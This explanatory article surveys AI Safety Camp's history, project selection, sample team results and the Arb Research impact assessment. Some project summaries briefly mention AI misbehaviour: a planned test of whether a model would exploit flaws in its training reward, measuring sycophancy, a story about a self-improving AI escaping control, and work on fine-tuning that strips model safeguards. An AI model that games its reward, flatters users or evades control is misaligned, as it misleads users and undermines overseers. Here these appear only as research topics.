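# AI Safety Camp's posts on LessWrong and the EA Forum: calls, project lists, retrospectives and funding appeals

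## What is AI Safety Camp, and how did it move from a retreat to an online program?

AI Safety Camp (AISC) is a non-profit research program in which small teams, mostly of newcomers to the field, work part-time for a few months on projects meant to reduce the risks from artificial intelligence. It began in 2018 as a ten-day retreat on Gran Canaria for 20 people. It now runs online once a year, from January to April, and had 159 participants in 2024. According to the EA Forum's *AI Safety Camp* page, it serves students and early-career researchers who want to reduce existential risk from AI, meaning the risk that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. Projects range from machine-learning experiments to law and campaigns to slow AI development. In *Funding case AI Safety Camp 11*, which the camp's co-founder Remmelt Ellen posted in December 2024, the organisers call it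 "part incubator and part talent funnel". Some projects continue after the camp as funded research or new organisations, and some participants discover that they want a job in the field and get one.

Much of the camp's public activity takes place on LessWrong and the EA Forum. LessWrong is a discussion forum where a large share of the informal writing on AI safety appears. The EA Forum belongs to effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing the most good with limited money and time. The organisers' early plans make it fairly clear why they post there. *The first AI Safety Camp & onwards* (Ellen and Linsefors, June 2018) described the camp as being for people "already on board with the general ideas" and ruled out trying to convert researchers from neighbouring fields. People who already accept those ideas are easiest to find on the forums they use. Funders are there too, including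 the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which supported several early camps and explains its grants on the EA Forum. Many teams also publish on the forums, and AI Safety Camp's own list of outputs has more blog posts than academic papers.

The camp's posts come in four kinds. A call invites people to lead or join a project, as *Invitation to lead a project at AI Safety Camp Virtual* did for the 2026 edition. A project list, such as *AI Safety Camp 2024*, describes the accepted projects so that readers can apply to a team. After a camp ends, a retrospective such as *AI Safety Camp 10 Outputs* (2025) gives the teams' summaries of what they made. A funding case sets out the camp's record and budget and asks for donations. LessWrong's moderators treat such posts a little differently from essays. They moved the camp's first proposal from the front page to a personal blog because it announced a project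 and asked readers to act, whereas front-page posts are supposed to explain something.

### The proposal of February 2018

Linda Linsefors started the project because she wanted people to work with. She had a doctorate in theoretical physics and had been studying AI safety for about a year. In November 2017 she went to the Effective Altruism Global conference in London to look for a solution that would also help others in her position. She left with a vague plan to rent a venue and invite people to try doing research together. Tom McGrath, a doctoral student in mathematics, overheard her describing it. Soon afterwards she met Ellen, who worked for Effective Altruism Netherlands, and the two set up a Facebook group through which Nandi Schoots and David Kristoffersson joined. All of them were volunteers.

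Their plan, *AI Safety Research Camp*, appeared on LessWrong in February 2018. The organisers thought AI safety had plenty of interested people but too few experts with time to train them, so they proposed an "on-ramp" that would need very little of the experts' time. About 20 researchers would form teams of three to five to work on topics they proposed themselves, in machine learning safety, policy and strategy, human values, or agent foundations (the theory of what a rational agent is and how it should reason). Each team would work online for several months, five to ten hours a week with a weekly meeting, and then everyone would meet for two weeks of full-time work to turn the results into first drafts of papers. Advisers would spend one or two sessions of several hours commenting on proposals at the start, and about as long reading drafts at the end.

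This design limited what the teams could work on. A project had to be tractable in a short time, close to existing work and easy to divide among several people. The organisers conceded that this favoured incremental research, but they accepted it because they were partly trying to produce researchers, who could take on riskier questions later.

The organisers set three targets. By the end of the camp, three of the five teams should have initial results and a draft that the advisers found promising. Within six months, there should be at least three draft papers that the research community considered promising. Within a year, at least three participants should have research funding or a research role in AI safety or strategy. The organisers did not say how they would establish whether a draft was considered promising. The career target is easier to check, but it would also count a participant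 who was about to be hired anyway.

### Gran Canaria, and what came of the targets

The organisers had planned a small pilot on Gran Canaria in April and a full camp in the summer. But 32 people applied, and the organisers had reserved an apartment for only twelve, so they booked a whole hostel and ran the full camp three months early. Five teams prepared online for roughly six weeks and met in Las Palmas from 12 to 22 April 2018. They spent most of the camp on research and gave presentations on the fourth day and at the end. Sessions on the fifth and sixth days helped teams that were stuck. The camp cost €11,572, or €579 per participant. Donors included the Centre for Effective Altruism and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety organisation.

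Ellen and Linsefors covered two of the three targets in their June report and omitted the one for drafts by the end of the camp. They considered the career target met less than a month after the camp. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had funded one team to continue its work on bounded rationality. At least two participants had changed their career plans towards AI safety, and eight more reported greater motivation or confidence. The target for papers had not yet been met, but one paper was in preparation. A commenter congratulated them on exceeding their goals, although they had not claimed to have done so.

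The career result is also weaker than it sounds, since many participants were already junior researchers or had made up their minds before they came. AI Safety Camp's list of outputs has only one paper from the first camp, a study of reinforcement learning in environments that react to the agent's own policy. It came out in December 2020, and NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted it for 2021. NeurIPS is a better venue than the workshop the organisers had imagined in their proposal, but the paper took more than two years instead of the six months they had hoped for.

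Experts were hard to reach even for a few hours, and many senior researchers answered slowly. Writing to them before the teams had topics risked approaching the wrong people, but waiting risked getting no answer in time. In the end teams had to contact advisers themselves. Forming teams was also difficult. The organisers had tried to admit people, choose topics and build teams all at once, and applicants accepted on condition that they found a team were unsure whether they had a place. The alternatives were to admit people first and build teams around them, or to choose the topics first and admit people who suited them.

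### Could universities do this better?

A commenter on the second camp's announcement, posted on the EA Forum in June 2018, noticed that attendance was free, asked who was paying, and argued that effective altruists' donations should not fund research before anyone had tried ordinary research grants. European doctoral grants already existed to find talented people, the commenter wrote, and the European Research Council had schemes for high-risk projects. The commenter suggested that donors who wanted AI safety research could ask experts for proposals and let each expert hire and guide junior researchers inside a university. The commenter also argued that policy makers would ignore results that had not gone through academic channels, and that anyone calling the camp an effective use of charity should show evidence that it was more likely than academic research to produce outstanding work.

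Ellen replied that this would be right if public grants took no more time to get than donations. But Ellen expected them to take much more, and thought the organisers would do better to spend that time improving the camps. Another defender added that AI safety was not yet well accepted in academia, and that Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in the field, was too big to consider such small projects. This defender argued that ideas with very high expected value are nearly always outside the mainstream when they most need money.

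The second camp cost less than €15,000, and for a sum that small the point about time seems right. But the commenter asked to see good applications that public funders had turned down, and nobody provided one. Nor did anyone compare the camp with a doctoral grant. The defenders' better argument was perhaps that the camp and the university served different purposes, since the camp was trying to help people get into academic research. In that case, the camp's value depends on what happened to those people afterwards, which no one could know in 2018.

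### From Prague to the online camp

Most of the first organisers were exhausted and did not want to run another camp soon. Some of the Gran Canaria participants and the Czech Association for Effective Altruism took over and held the second camp at Louti, near Prague, in October 2018. The 21 people who filled in the feedback form rated the ten days together at 4.48 out of 5 and the online preparation at 3.33. One complained that it was hard to do mathematics over the internet. Another thought being in the same place was vital for agreeing on what the team was doing, but less so for the work itself.

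The organisers planned to hold the third camp in Blackpool, at a hotel that gave researchers free accommodation, but it took place in Madrid in the spring of 2019. Ellen, who was burned out at the time and ran the camp across rooms in a hotel, later counted it among the two lowest-quality editions. The other was the fourth, which was the first held online.

AI Safety Camp moved online because of the COVID-19 pandemic. *Apply for AI Safety Camp Toronto 2020!*, posted in January 2020, announced the first camp in North America for early May, with a grant from the LTFF to cover participants' room and board. When the pandemic began, the organisers quickly switched to a virtual camp of the same ten-day length. They had budgeted about $40,000 but spent about $11,000, and the remaining money paid for the whole fifth edition.

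With more time to plan, the organizers dropped the ten-day format. The fifth edition lasted four months, with intensive coworking sprints and a final weekend of presentations, as Ellen described in *How teams went about their research at AI Safety Camp* (June 2021). For the sixth edition, the organizers also changed who chose the topics. *Applications for AI Safety Camp 2022 Now Open!* listed problems that established researchers such as John Wentworth and Beth Barnes had set and would supervise, and was aimed at people who did not yet trust themselves to pick a research problem.

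The table below uses AI Safety Camp's statistics on its first ten editions, except where the camp's posts give a more plausible or complete number. For example, the statistics list twelve teams but only 22 participants for the fifth edition, while Ellen's retrospective describes six teams of three to five. The 2026 project count comes from *AI Safety Camp 11 (Virtual Edition 2026)*, a third-party events listing by the Applied Adversarial Epistemics Tracker.

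| Edition | Dates | Place or format | Participants | Projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2018 | Las Palmas, Gran Canaria | 20 | 5 |
| 2 | October 2018 | Louti, near Prague | 27 | 10 |
| 3 | April–May 2019 | Madrid | 28 | 9 |
| 4 | May 2020 | Online (planned for Toronto) | 24 | 6 |
| 5 | January–May 2021 | Online | 22 | 6 |
| 6 | January–June 2022 | Online | 45 | 13 |
| 7 | October 2022 | Louti, by invitation | 11 | 3 |
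| 8 | March–June 2023 | Online | 65, plus 14 research leads | 14 |
| 9 | January–April 2024 | Online | 159 | 29 |
| 10 | January–April 2025 | Online | 156, plus 31 research leads | 31 |
| 11 | January–April 2026 | Online | | 27 |

The clearest benefit of going online was lower cost. Madrid cost €750 per participant, the next two editions about $465, and the sixth $67 to run. By 2024 the camp itself cost $160, for one software subscription, and stipends of $93,600 made up nearly all other spending on participants. Applications rose from 39 for the fifth edition to 229 for the sixth, but both were online, so the well-known mentors or growing interest in the field probably contributed more to that growth than the format did.

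Participants rated the online camps somewhat lower than the in-person ones. The average rating was about 4.75 out of 5 in the first two editions and 4.46 in Madrid, then 3.83 in the first virtual edition and between 3.9 and 4.2 in later ones. The camp reworded the question in 2020, so part of the drop may come from the wording. Better evidence comes from a question the organisers added that year, which asked how likely participants were to contact others for help. For members of their own team, the average has stayed above or close to 4. For people outside the team, it fell from 3.28 in 2020 to 2.50 in 2023 and 2024. The online format can't be the only cause, because participants in a camp of 150 know a smaller share of the others, and the in-person camps never asked this question. Still, the 2018 proposal gave contact between people on different projects as one reason for meeting in person.

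The organisers returned to a retreat once. The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) grant list includes $85,000 for a "virtual and physical camp", which covered the sixth edition and was also meant for the seventh, an invitation-only camp at Louti in October 2022. Eleven people came, in three groups, at a cost of about $2,000 each, excluding stipends that the organisers had promised but could not pay after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Every edition since has been online. The most likely reason is the lower cost, as the camp had lost a large grant by early 2023.

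Since the eighth edition, the camp has chosen projects before people. A research lead (called a "project lead" since the 2026 edition) proposes a project, picks the team and works on the project throughout. This settles how teams form, which had troubled the organisers on Gran Canaria, and projects no longer have to wait for a senior researcher to answer an email. The organisers' time is now the limit instead. In *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10* (April 2024), Linsefors named individual feedback on every proposal as the camp's biggest bottleneck. The weekly schedule closely resembles the preparation phase of the 2018 plan, with about ten hours of work and a team meeting each week, but the retreat that was supposed to follow is gone.

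### The organisers

Nearly every early camp had different organisers. Johannes Heidecke and Jan Kulveit were among those for Prague, Sebastian Kosch and JJ Hepburn were among those for the camp planned for Toronto, and Adam Shimi helped run the sixth. Anne Wissemann worked on the first two. Ellen worked on all ten editions up to 2025, though only as an adviser in Prague. Linsefors stopped organising after Gran Canaria and returned for the eighth edition. In 2024 she and Ellen ran the ninth, the largest until then, by themselves. Ellen handled projects to stop or pause AI, and Linsefors handled everything else.

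Robert Kralisch, who had led a project in the eighth edition, joined them for the tenth. In the plans for the eleventh, Kralisch would coordinate conceptual and technical safety research, Ellen would continue coordinating the stop/pause projects, and Linsefors would take a break from organising but stay on as an adviser.

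## How does a project get from a call to a finished result?

An AI Safety Camp project takes about eight months to get from the call to the final presentations. For the 2025 edition, Linsefors, Ellen and Kralisch (2024) asked for project ideas on 23 August 2024 in *Invitation to lead a project at AI Safety Camp (Virtual Edition, 2025)*, and the teams were due to present their results on the last weekend of April 2025. The organisers help applicants improve their plans in early autumn and publish the accepted projects in late October or November. Project leads choose their teams before Christmas, and the teams start work in mid-January. The table shows the dates the organisers set for three editions.

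| Step | 2024 edition | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leads apply by | 6 October | 22 September | 28 September |
| Revised plans due | 3 November | 20 October | 19 October |
| Project list comes out | 10 November | 25 October | 25 October |
| Team members apply by | 1 December | 17 November | 23 November |
| Leads choose teams by | 22 December | 22 December | 21 December |
| Teams work | 15 January–28 April | 13 January–25 April | 12 January–19 April |
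| Final presentations | 25–28 April | 26–27 April | 24–27 April |

### What a lead has to supply

The lead's idea does not have to be original, but the organisers want leads to understand it, know why they want to work on it, and cite anyone they took it from. In its call for 2024, AI Safety Camp allowed one person to lead two projects but advised against it. Since the 2025 edition, it has allowed each lead only one project and required at least ten hours a week, which comes to about 140 hours over the 14 weeks of the 2026 camp.

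The lead of a research project needs some research experience. One year of a doctorate, an internship at an AI safety organisation, or taking part in an earlier AI Safety Camp is enough. Team members can therefore return as leads, and at least six of the 27 projects for 2026 had a lead who had been on someone else's team in 2025.

Before the 2026 camp, people who proposed projects to stop or restrict AI development had to meet the same requirement. They must now have overseen the kind of work they propose, such as organising tech workers, or have a solid plan to recruit teammates who have. The new rule suits these projects better, since a year of a doctorate is poor evidence that a person can run a campaign. The old rule may also have kept suitable people out. When AI Safety Camp opened team applications for 2025, two of the five projects to stop or pause AI still had no lead.

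Leads fill in a template with their plan, how much time they will commit, who contributed to the idea and what roles the team needs to fill. A team normally has three to five members, including the lead. Everyone who applies by the deadline gets at least one call with an organiser. The organisers, former leads and a few other people they trust then comment on the plan, and the organisers judge only the revised version. An applicant with a rough idea therefore has three or four weeks to turn it into a workable project with this feedback.

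### What makes a plan acceptable

The organisers use the same four criteria in all three calls. They look first at the theory of change, meaning the steps by which the project is supposed to reduce the risks from AI. A remote team must also be able to do the project in three months, and the organisers suggest that ambitious applicants pick a smaller part of their goal. Applicants must also consider what harm the project could do. The most common danger is that safety research also makes AI more capable, and the organisers reject any project they expect to help capabilities more than safety. Finally, they ask whether the lead has the skills, commitment and time to finish the project.

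Joel Christoph's project, on AI Safety Camp's 2026 list, is a good example of a theory of change. Christoph proposed to simulate a market in permits for large AI training runs, where companies may report dishonestly and inspectors can't catch everyone. The theory is that better-designed permits would make limits on computing power easier to enforce, which would put companies under less pressure to scale up unsafely. The team would write a working paper and a checklist for regulators. Christoph ruled out any work on capabilities.

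This chain depends on some government adopting such permits, which a team of newcomers can hardly bring about. The organisers ask how the world would be safer if the project succeeded, not how likely it is to succeed, and none of their criteria compares a project with the others. A project with little chance of success can therefore pass if its steps make sense and it is unlikely to do harm. The organisers' time limits the number of projects more firmly. In *Funding case AI Safety Camp 11*, they offered to host 25 projects with two organisers and 35 with a third.

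Each organiser looks after a different stream of projects. For 2024, the streams were "To not build uncontrollable AI" and "Everything else". The first stream was for work to restrict companies from scaling up their models. It was based on the assumption that nobody could control artificial general intelligence (AGI) well enough to keep it safe. AGI means AI that can do most intellectual work that people can. The second stream was open to any other idea, including ways to control AGI.

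The organiser whose ideas best match the applicant's helps to develop the plan, so one sympathetic person probably decides most cases. A campaigner would not have to persuade Kralisch, who handles the technical research, that campaigns work, and an alignment researcher would not have to persuade Ellen, who has led a project to prove that AGI is uncontainable. This gives the camp a wide range of projects, but the organiser with the strongest doubts about a project may have little say in whether it runs. Funders and critics have objected to how wide the range is.

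### Choosing and running a team

Once the organisers have published the list, people apply to particular projects. AI Safety Camp told applicants for 2024 to write with the lead of their favourite project in mind, since the organisers would get involved only if a project received an overwhelming number of applications. Leads interviewed candidates in December. Many roles required some knowledge of AI safety, mathematics or machine learning, but some projects had roles for lawyers, designers or marketers. This arrangement saves the organisers a lot of work, but it also means that leads who may never have hired anyone choose most of the participants.

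Each team in 2024 had a coordinator as well as a lead. The coordinator scheduled meetings, checked how everyone was getting on, and otherwise did the same work as the rest of the team. Members had to give at least five hours a week. By 2026 the expectation had risen to ten hours, according to the Applied Adversarial Epistemics Tracker. For 2024 the organisers expected to offer stipends of about $1,000 to each member and $1,500 to each lead, but they had no money for stipends when they invited leads for 2026.

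A team can suffer badly if it loses its lead, but one team in the 2023 edition managed well after its lead fell ill right at the start. According to AI Safety Camp's summary, the eleven other members split the work into six smaller projects on using language models to help people think and write, and built several working tools. A team of three would have had fewer people to take over.

At the end of the camp, all teams present their results online. The organisers advise people not to commit at the start to working beyond that point, but encourage teams that work well together to continue.

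### How the project lists changed

The number of projects roughly doubled between 2023 and 2024 and has stayed close to 30 since. In 2024, 25 of the 29 came under "Everything else", which ranged from the inner workings of language models to economic safety nets for people who might lose their jobs to AGI. The 2025 categories were more informative and included, besides Stop/Pause AI, evaluating risks, agent foundations, preventing misuse, training aligned AIs, and mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their answers.

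The share of projects that aim directly at stopping or slowing AI has probably grown only modestly. Stop/Pause projects made up four of the 29 in 2024 and five of the 32 listed for 2025, or about 15% in each year. The first eight of the 27 projects for 2026 (30%) were advocacy or something close to it, but three of those were about the psychological harms of chatbots, consumer pressure on AI companies, and public influence over how organisations deploy AI. Without those three, the share is 19%.

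Other people have started to use such lists as evidence about the whole field. Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (December 2026) sorts the publicly listed projects of AI Safety Camp, SPAR, Pivotal and MATS by theme. MATS is a selective full-time program with established mentors. Garg treats each project as a bet on what the next researchers should learn. At AI Safety Camp, however, a fairly junior lead often makes that bet, so the camp's list is better evidence of what people entering the field want to work on than of what its senior researchers consider promising.

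### From the listing to the reported result

Egg Syntax's 2025 project kept closely to its plan to test whether language models can do science on a subject they know nothing about. The team generated small artificial worlds with random laws and had models form and test hypotheses about them. In AI Safety Camp's post of outputs from that edition, the team reported that the leading models of the time could do this, though not yet reliably. The team took this as a reason to expect AGI sooner, because it suggested that the existing design of language models could scale to AGI.

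Benjamin Kolb's project, also for 2025, continued work from the 2023 camp, where Kolb had been on a team studying soft optimisation. In soft optimisation, an AI deliberately stops short of maximising its goal in case the goal is slightly wrong. The 2023 team had meant to investigate variations on a method called quantilisation but spent most of its time on the philosophy of agents. Kolb proposed to put the method into practice. A system using quantilisation takes the options a reference policy would choose among and picks at random from the best-scoring share of them, instead of always taking the top one. The 2025 team compared this with the common approach of penalising a system for departing from the reference policy. Quantilisation did better in both tests, one in ordinary reinforcement learning and one with a language model. But the result is based on only those two tests, because the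 team had trouble finding tests with a suitable reference policy.

The advocacy projects are harder to assess. One of the two that had no lead in October 2024 was a video campaign for Stop AI, an activist group that wants a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. The plan was to get a million people a week to watch experts, teachers, nurses and others explain why they wanted to stop AI, and to invite viewers to a call where they could join a protest or donate. A team of two eventually took it on. They made short videos and tweets, handed out flyers in San Francisco several days a week for three months, and talked to thousands of people. Their summary gives no viewer numbers to compare with the target.

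The other project without a lead was to write a white paper on a worldwide pause in training runs larger than GPT-4's, for policymakers attending AI summits. Seven people joined and looked for points in AI training supply chains where someone could intervene. Their one-sentence summary describes the subject but includes no findings.

A 2023 governance project had a clearer result. Koen Holtman's team drafted text for the technical standards that support the European Union's AI Act, mainly on managing the risks of general-purpose models. Holtman and some outside collaborators belonged to the European committee writing the standards, so they could propose the text themselves. The project continued as the AI Standards Lab, which has received $594,000 in grants by the organisers' count. The Stop AI and white-paper teams described no comparable route to the decision-makers.

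Some teams did something quite different from what they had proposed. Sohaib Imran's 2025 project was supposed to test whether a language model that had read about flaws in its training reward would learn to exploit them. The team instead measured whether larger models revise their beliefs more consistently with Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, and found some evidence that they do. Lukasz Bartoszcze planned to study how safety varies between languages, but the team's summary describes a survey of methods for detecting and editing concepts inside a model. The organisers expect changes like these and make the lead responsible for choosing the new direction. However, they accepted the original plan because of its theory of change, which may not apply to the new one.

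Alice Rigg's team changed its subject and then got stuck. Rigg had proposed to study a simplified kind of network that is easier to interpret, but part of the team worked instead on sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity down into simpler features but always leave some of it unexplained. To find out what this remainder does, they removed it. The model then failed at a grammar task, but it recovered when they restored a small group of features in its middle and later layers. They suspected that the remainder contained features spread across several layers, but to check this they had to train another tool, and they could not get past that step. Their tests of a second explanation were inconclusive. The team reported these problems and suggested how someone could continue.

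For a 2023 project, Paul Bricman had trained a language model by rewarding it for winning debates against itself, in the hope of making it more rational. Over three months, the team tested the model, read the relevant philosophy and found fundamental problems with the proposal, which was a useful result. "Agentic Mess", from the same edition, is a fictional story by Karl von Wendt's team about open-source developers whose self-improving AI gets out of control.

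At least three projects from the 2025 list are missing from the outputs post, including one on measuring sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear. These projects may have stopped early or never found a team. The outputs post alone therefore gives too favourable an impression of how many projects finish.

In their fundraiser for the twelfth edition, AI Safety Camp's organisers said they planned to examine applicants' research assumptions more rigorously before accepting a project. They also wanted to develop their own projects on neglected subjects, particularly slowing down AI. Stricter checks might catch problems like Bricman's before a team forms, but they would take more of the organisers' time unless the organisers accepted fewer projects.

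## What do the retrospectives show about its effect?

AI Safety Camp probably turns a small share of its participants into AI safety researchers who would otherwise have done something else. Holton and Yagudin (2024), in *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)*, estimate that share at 5–10% and the cost of each new researcher at roughly $12,000 to $30,000. The camp's organisers paid Arb Research, a consultancy, $10,000 for the assessment. Nobody has published a better estimate, but this one depends mainly on eight people from the 2020–2022 camps, and the camp has changed its format since.

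### How Arb counted new researchers

Arb Research first had to decide what to count. Holton and Yagudin borrowed a model from the economics of growth, in which a field's productivity is the product of four factors:

field productivity = number of researchers × effort × productivity of each researcher × allocation of researchers to projects

Effort, productivity and allocation all have a ceiling (there are only so many working hours in a day, for example), but the number of researchers can keep growing. Holton and Yagudin also doubted that such a short program could permanently change people's working habits. They therefore focused on the conversion rate, the share of participants who become AI safety researchers and would not have done so without the camp.

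They surveyed participants of all editions, and 24 of 249 replied. People with strong feelings about a program are more likely to answer such surveys, so they also looked up the careers of 101 people from the fourth, fifth and sixth editions. These editions were old enough for participants to have published since, and all three took place online.

Of the 101 people, 21 had published nothing on AI before the camp and at least one thing afterwards, not counting the camp project or any continuation of it. If the camp gets credit for all of them, its conversion rate is 20.8%. Holton and Yagudin then removed everyone who already had research experience in AI or a related field, which left eight people, or 7.9%. In the survey, four of the 24 respondents (16.7%) said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research. Another eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were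 already taking. If the camp converted nobody who ignored the survey, the rate is four in 249, or 1.6%. Holton considered 7.9% the most reasonable figure and was 70% confident that a camp run the same way would convert 5–10%.

The 1.6% figure is probably too low. If the eight people from the tracking are genuine converts, the rate is at least eight in 249, or 3.2%, even if no other edition converted anyone.

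The 7.9% could be too high or too low. With a sample of 101, the true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 15% by chance alone. Holton and Yagudin pointed out that people who apply to the camp are already interested in AI safety. Some of the eight might therefore have entered the field without it. But the method also misses people who went into AI safety without publishing, and people whose only publications continued their camp project. It also doesn't count the benefit of helping people enter the field sooner. Ariel Gil, who works at the AI Standards Lab, guessed that getting a full-time job in the field would have taken at least a year longer without the camp.

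A comparison with rejected applicants would have helped, and the sixth edition had plenty of them because it turned away most of its applicants. The camp presumably admitted the stronger applicants, but the comparison would still have given some idea of how many people enter the field without attending. Many clearly do, since 48 of the 101 people Arb tracked had some publication on AI or AI safety, six times the number Arb considered likely converts.

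Holton and Yagudin also made a slip in the report, using four "pivotal" respondents in their calculation but mentioning five when they described the typical researcher the camp produces. Using five changes little, raising the survey rate to 20.8% and the lowest estimate to 2.0%. It matters more that one of the five was Gavin Leech, a co-founder of Arb.

### What does a new researcher cost?

The organisers had proposed to spend between $60,000 and $300,000 a year, and Arb assumed 100 participants. At the lower budget and a 10% conversion rate, the cost is $60,000 / (100 × 0.10), or $6,000 per new researcher. At the higher budget and a 5% rate, it is $60,000. The headline range of $12,000 to $30,000 excludes both figures because it pairs the lower budget with the 5% rate and the higher budget with the 10% rate. This pairing would make sense if the extra money doubled the conversion rate, but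 Holton and Yagudin gave no evidence that it does.

The table gives the results of the same sum for a wider range of rates.

| Conversion rate | Basis | Cost at $60,000 a year | Cost at $300,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20.8% | Everyone who first published after the camp | $2,900 | $14,400 |
| 10% | Top of Arb's range | $6,000 | $30,000 |
| 5% | Bottom of Arb's range | $12,000 | $60,000 |
| 1.6% | Four in 249 | $37,000 | $187,000 |

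The budget changes the cost by a factor of five, and the conversion rate changes it by a factor of 13.

Holton and Yagudin judged whether these costs were reasonable by comparing them with grants in the LTFF's database. The fund paid an average of $53,000 for someone to spend a year learning the skills for AI safety research, and about $80,000 for a year of a researcher's work. The camp seemed to cost about the same or less, even if every training grant had produced a researcher who would not otherwise have worked in the field.

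This conclusion is fairly safe for a cheap camp. With a budget of $60,000, the camp needs to convert only 1.1% of its participants to match the $53,000, so it would do so even at the lowest rate in the table. With $300,000 it needs to convert 5.7%, and would fall short at the bottom of Arb's range.

Arb warned that the comparison is imperfect because the camp and the grants help people at different stages. Someone who discovers the field through the camp may still need a year's training grant before doing useful research, so a funder would have to pay for both. Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, objected to a related comparison between spending $80,000 on an existing researcher and about $40,000 on creating a new one. Kidd called this a false equivalence if you can't have one without the other, and thought a shortage of training and mentors held the field back more than a shortage of money. Holton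 agreed that programs at different stages complement each other.

Holton and Yagudin also conceded that producing more researchers would not advance the field if it lacked the money to employ them. By the time of the funding case for the eleventh edition, AI Safety Camp's organisers thought the bottlenecks had shifted to salary funding and organisational management. If they are right, a new researcher is worth less than Arb's comparison suggests.

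In the comments, Holton tried to convert the estimate into years of research. At $30,000 per researcher and ten years of work from each, a million dollars would buy 333 years, which seemed similar to the Center for AI Safety's estimate for another training program. Joel Becker replied that the Center discounts future research by 20% a year, so even an endless career is worth only five years, and that it counts an engineer's work as a tenth of a scientist's. Holton lowered the figure to about 75 and added that a three-year delay before people enter the field would halve that. Together, these corrections cut the original estimate by a factor of about nine without changing the conversion rate.

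### Does the estimate apply to the present camp?

Jan Kulveit, who had helped organise the Prague camp, thought the basic problem was treating all the camps as one, since their format, leadership and participants had differed so much. Holton replied that he therefore trusted the tracking of the three online editions more than the survey. Leech agreed and added that the result probably doesn't generalise. For Leech, the main benefit of the first camp had been encouragement to take up research at all, which he imagined would work far better in person.

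Even the three tracked editions differed in length and in who chose the topics. The research leads who have run the teams since the eighth edition are also much less experienced than the sixth edition's mentors, and an evaluator for the LTFF thought the later leads were much weaker than those of earlier years. But Kidd pointed out that Arb had ignored the value of teaching people to lead research, which he considered one of the scarcest skills in the field. Holton thought this would make a good follow-up study.

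Linsefors said in January 2024 that Arb would publish a second report. It would include interviews with the camp's most successful alumni, and people who had attended several programs would say how much each had helped them. By May 2026, Holton's LessWrong page still had only the first report, by Holton and Yagudin. There seems to be no newer estimate of the conversion rate, and so none for the camp in its present form.

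### Can an assessment be independent if the camp paid for it?

Many of the objections appeared under Ellen and Linsefors (2024), *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, an appeal for donations that quoted Arb's cost range. Thomas Kwa complained there that the camp had commissioned the assessment. Arb's directors, Leech and Yagudin, had also both taken part in the camp and had friends among its alumni, and Arb invited them and the organisers to comment on a draft.

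Arb disclosed all this. Ellen replied that the organisers had asked for neutral research and that Arb had chosen Holton, who had no connection with the camp, to lead it. Ellen still thought readers should take the report "with a grain of salt" and look for unsound premises. On LessWrong, the organisers added that they were unlikely to hire Arb again. A commenter thought this helped only a little, because people feel indebted to whoever has paid them, and Arb has other clients to think of.

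The counts and the formula are public, so anyone can redo the calculation with a different rate. The choice of the eight likely converts is harder to check, because Holton and Yagudin named only two of them: Fabien Roger, who had gone on to Redwood Research, and Alex Mallen, who was at EleutherAI. Readers have to trust Holton's judgement about the other six.

### Papers and the quality of research

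Holton and Yagudin did not try to assess the quality of anyone's research because they thought it too difficult. Kwa objected that the number of researchers is a poor measure because impact is heavy-tailed, meaning that a few people produce most of the value. Eight new researchers might produce a great deal of value or almost none. Kwa would have preferred to add up the value of recent alumni's later research, but didn't have time.

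Linsefors agreed that this mattered and said the camp had some very successful alumni, but she was less sure how many of them would have succeeded anyway. Lucius Bushnaq, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, gave the strongest testimony. He had attended the sixth edition, was still working on the project he began there, and thought there was a good chance he would never have entered the field without the camp. He also donated €5,000 to the camp.

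Later grants to camp projects also support Kwa's point. AI Safety Camp counts about $1.4 million for eleven projects, and four of them received 92% of it. The AI Standards Lab received the most. Over a fifth of the total, $305,000, went to a project led by Ellen, one of the camp's organisers, on why AGI can't be controlled.

Kwa's other evidence was that the camp had produced few papers recently. All but two of the papers listed in the camp's fundraiser dated from 2021 or earlier, and of those two, one was in what Kwa called a second-tier journal and the other was at a workshop. Bushnaq replied that the list had only eight papers since 2018, so the rate had hardly dropped. That is roughly true of papers per year, but the camp had grown. The first five editions had about 120 participants and six papers, while the next three had 135 participants and at most two papers. However, the later teams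 had less time to publish, and the list seems to omit a paper on how neural networks solve mazes, which a team from the eighth edition released in December 2023.

Linsefors said most of the camp's value comes from what people learn, and that many alumni had publications that weren't on the list. Ellen added that the organisers don't aim for prestigious venues, and that much of the AI safety research people now value first appeared without peer review. But Ellen accepted papers, grants and jobs as a sanity check, and said a relative decline in later editions would be concerning. Papers per participant did decline up to 2023, which is some reason for concern by that standard. The ninth edition did better in absolute terms, as its teams wrote at least four papers, two of them on protecting language models against fine-tuning that removes their safeguards.

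Hardly anyone has compared the camp's research with work done elsewhere. One LessWrong commenter judged the 2023 team's report on soft optimisation slightly worse than one of the commenter's own posts, which had taken nine person-weeks and was not quite good enough to publish. The commenter estimated that the camp team had spent 24 person-weeks on the report. A team member put the figure at 12 to 15 and said the team were beginners who had spent much of that time learning the subject.

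### Assessments the camp did not pay for

In reply to Kwa, Linsefors pointed to two assessments that the camp had not commissioned. One was *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp* (2022) by Charlie Steiner, an independent alignment researcher who interviewed participants and mentors. Before the interviews, Steiner expected 35% of the camp's value to come from helping people signal their ability to employers, 25% from the research itself and 15% from learning. Afterwards, he attributed 35% to people testing whether the work suited them, 30% to signalling and 15% to the research. These figures are impressions, and he did not say how many people he had interviewed.

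Steiner's account gives less reason than Arb's to think that the camp turns people into alignment researchers. The participants he met had already spent a year or more thinking about AI alignment, and he warned that the camp selects people who are becoming more involved anyway. Some people decided that alignment research was not for them, which Steiner considered a success because they found out without losing much. A count of new researchers leaves out this benefit. Mentors mattered less than he had expected, because few could give a team much time. This is mildly encouraging for the present format, which has no mentors.

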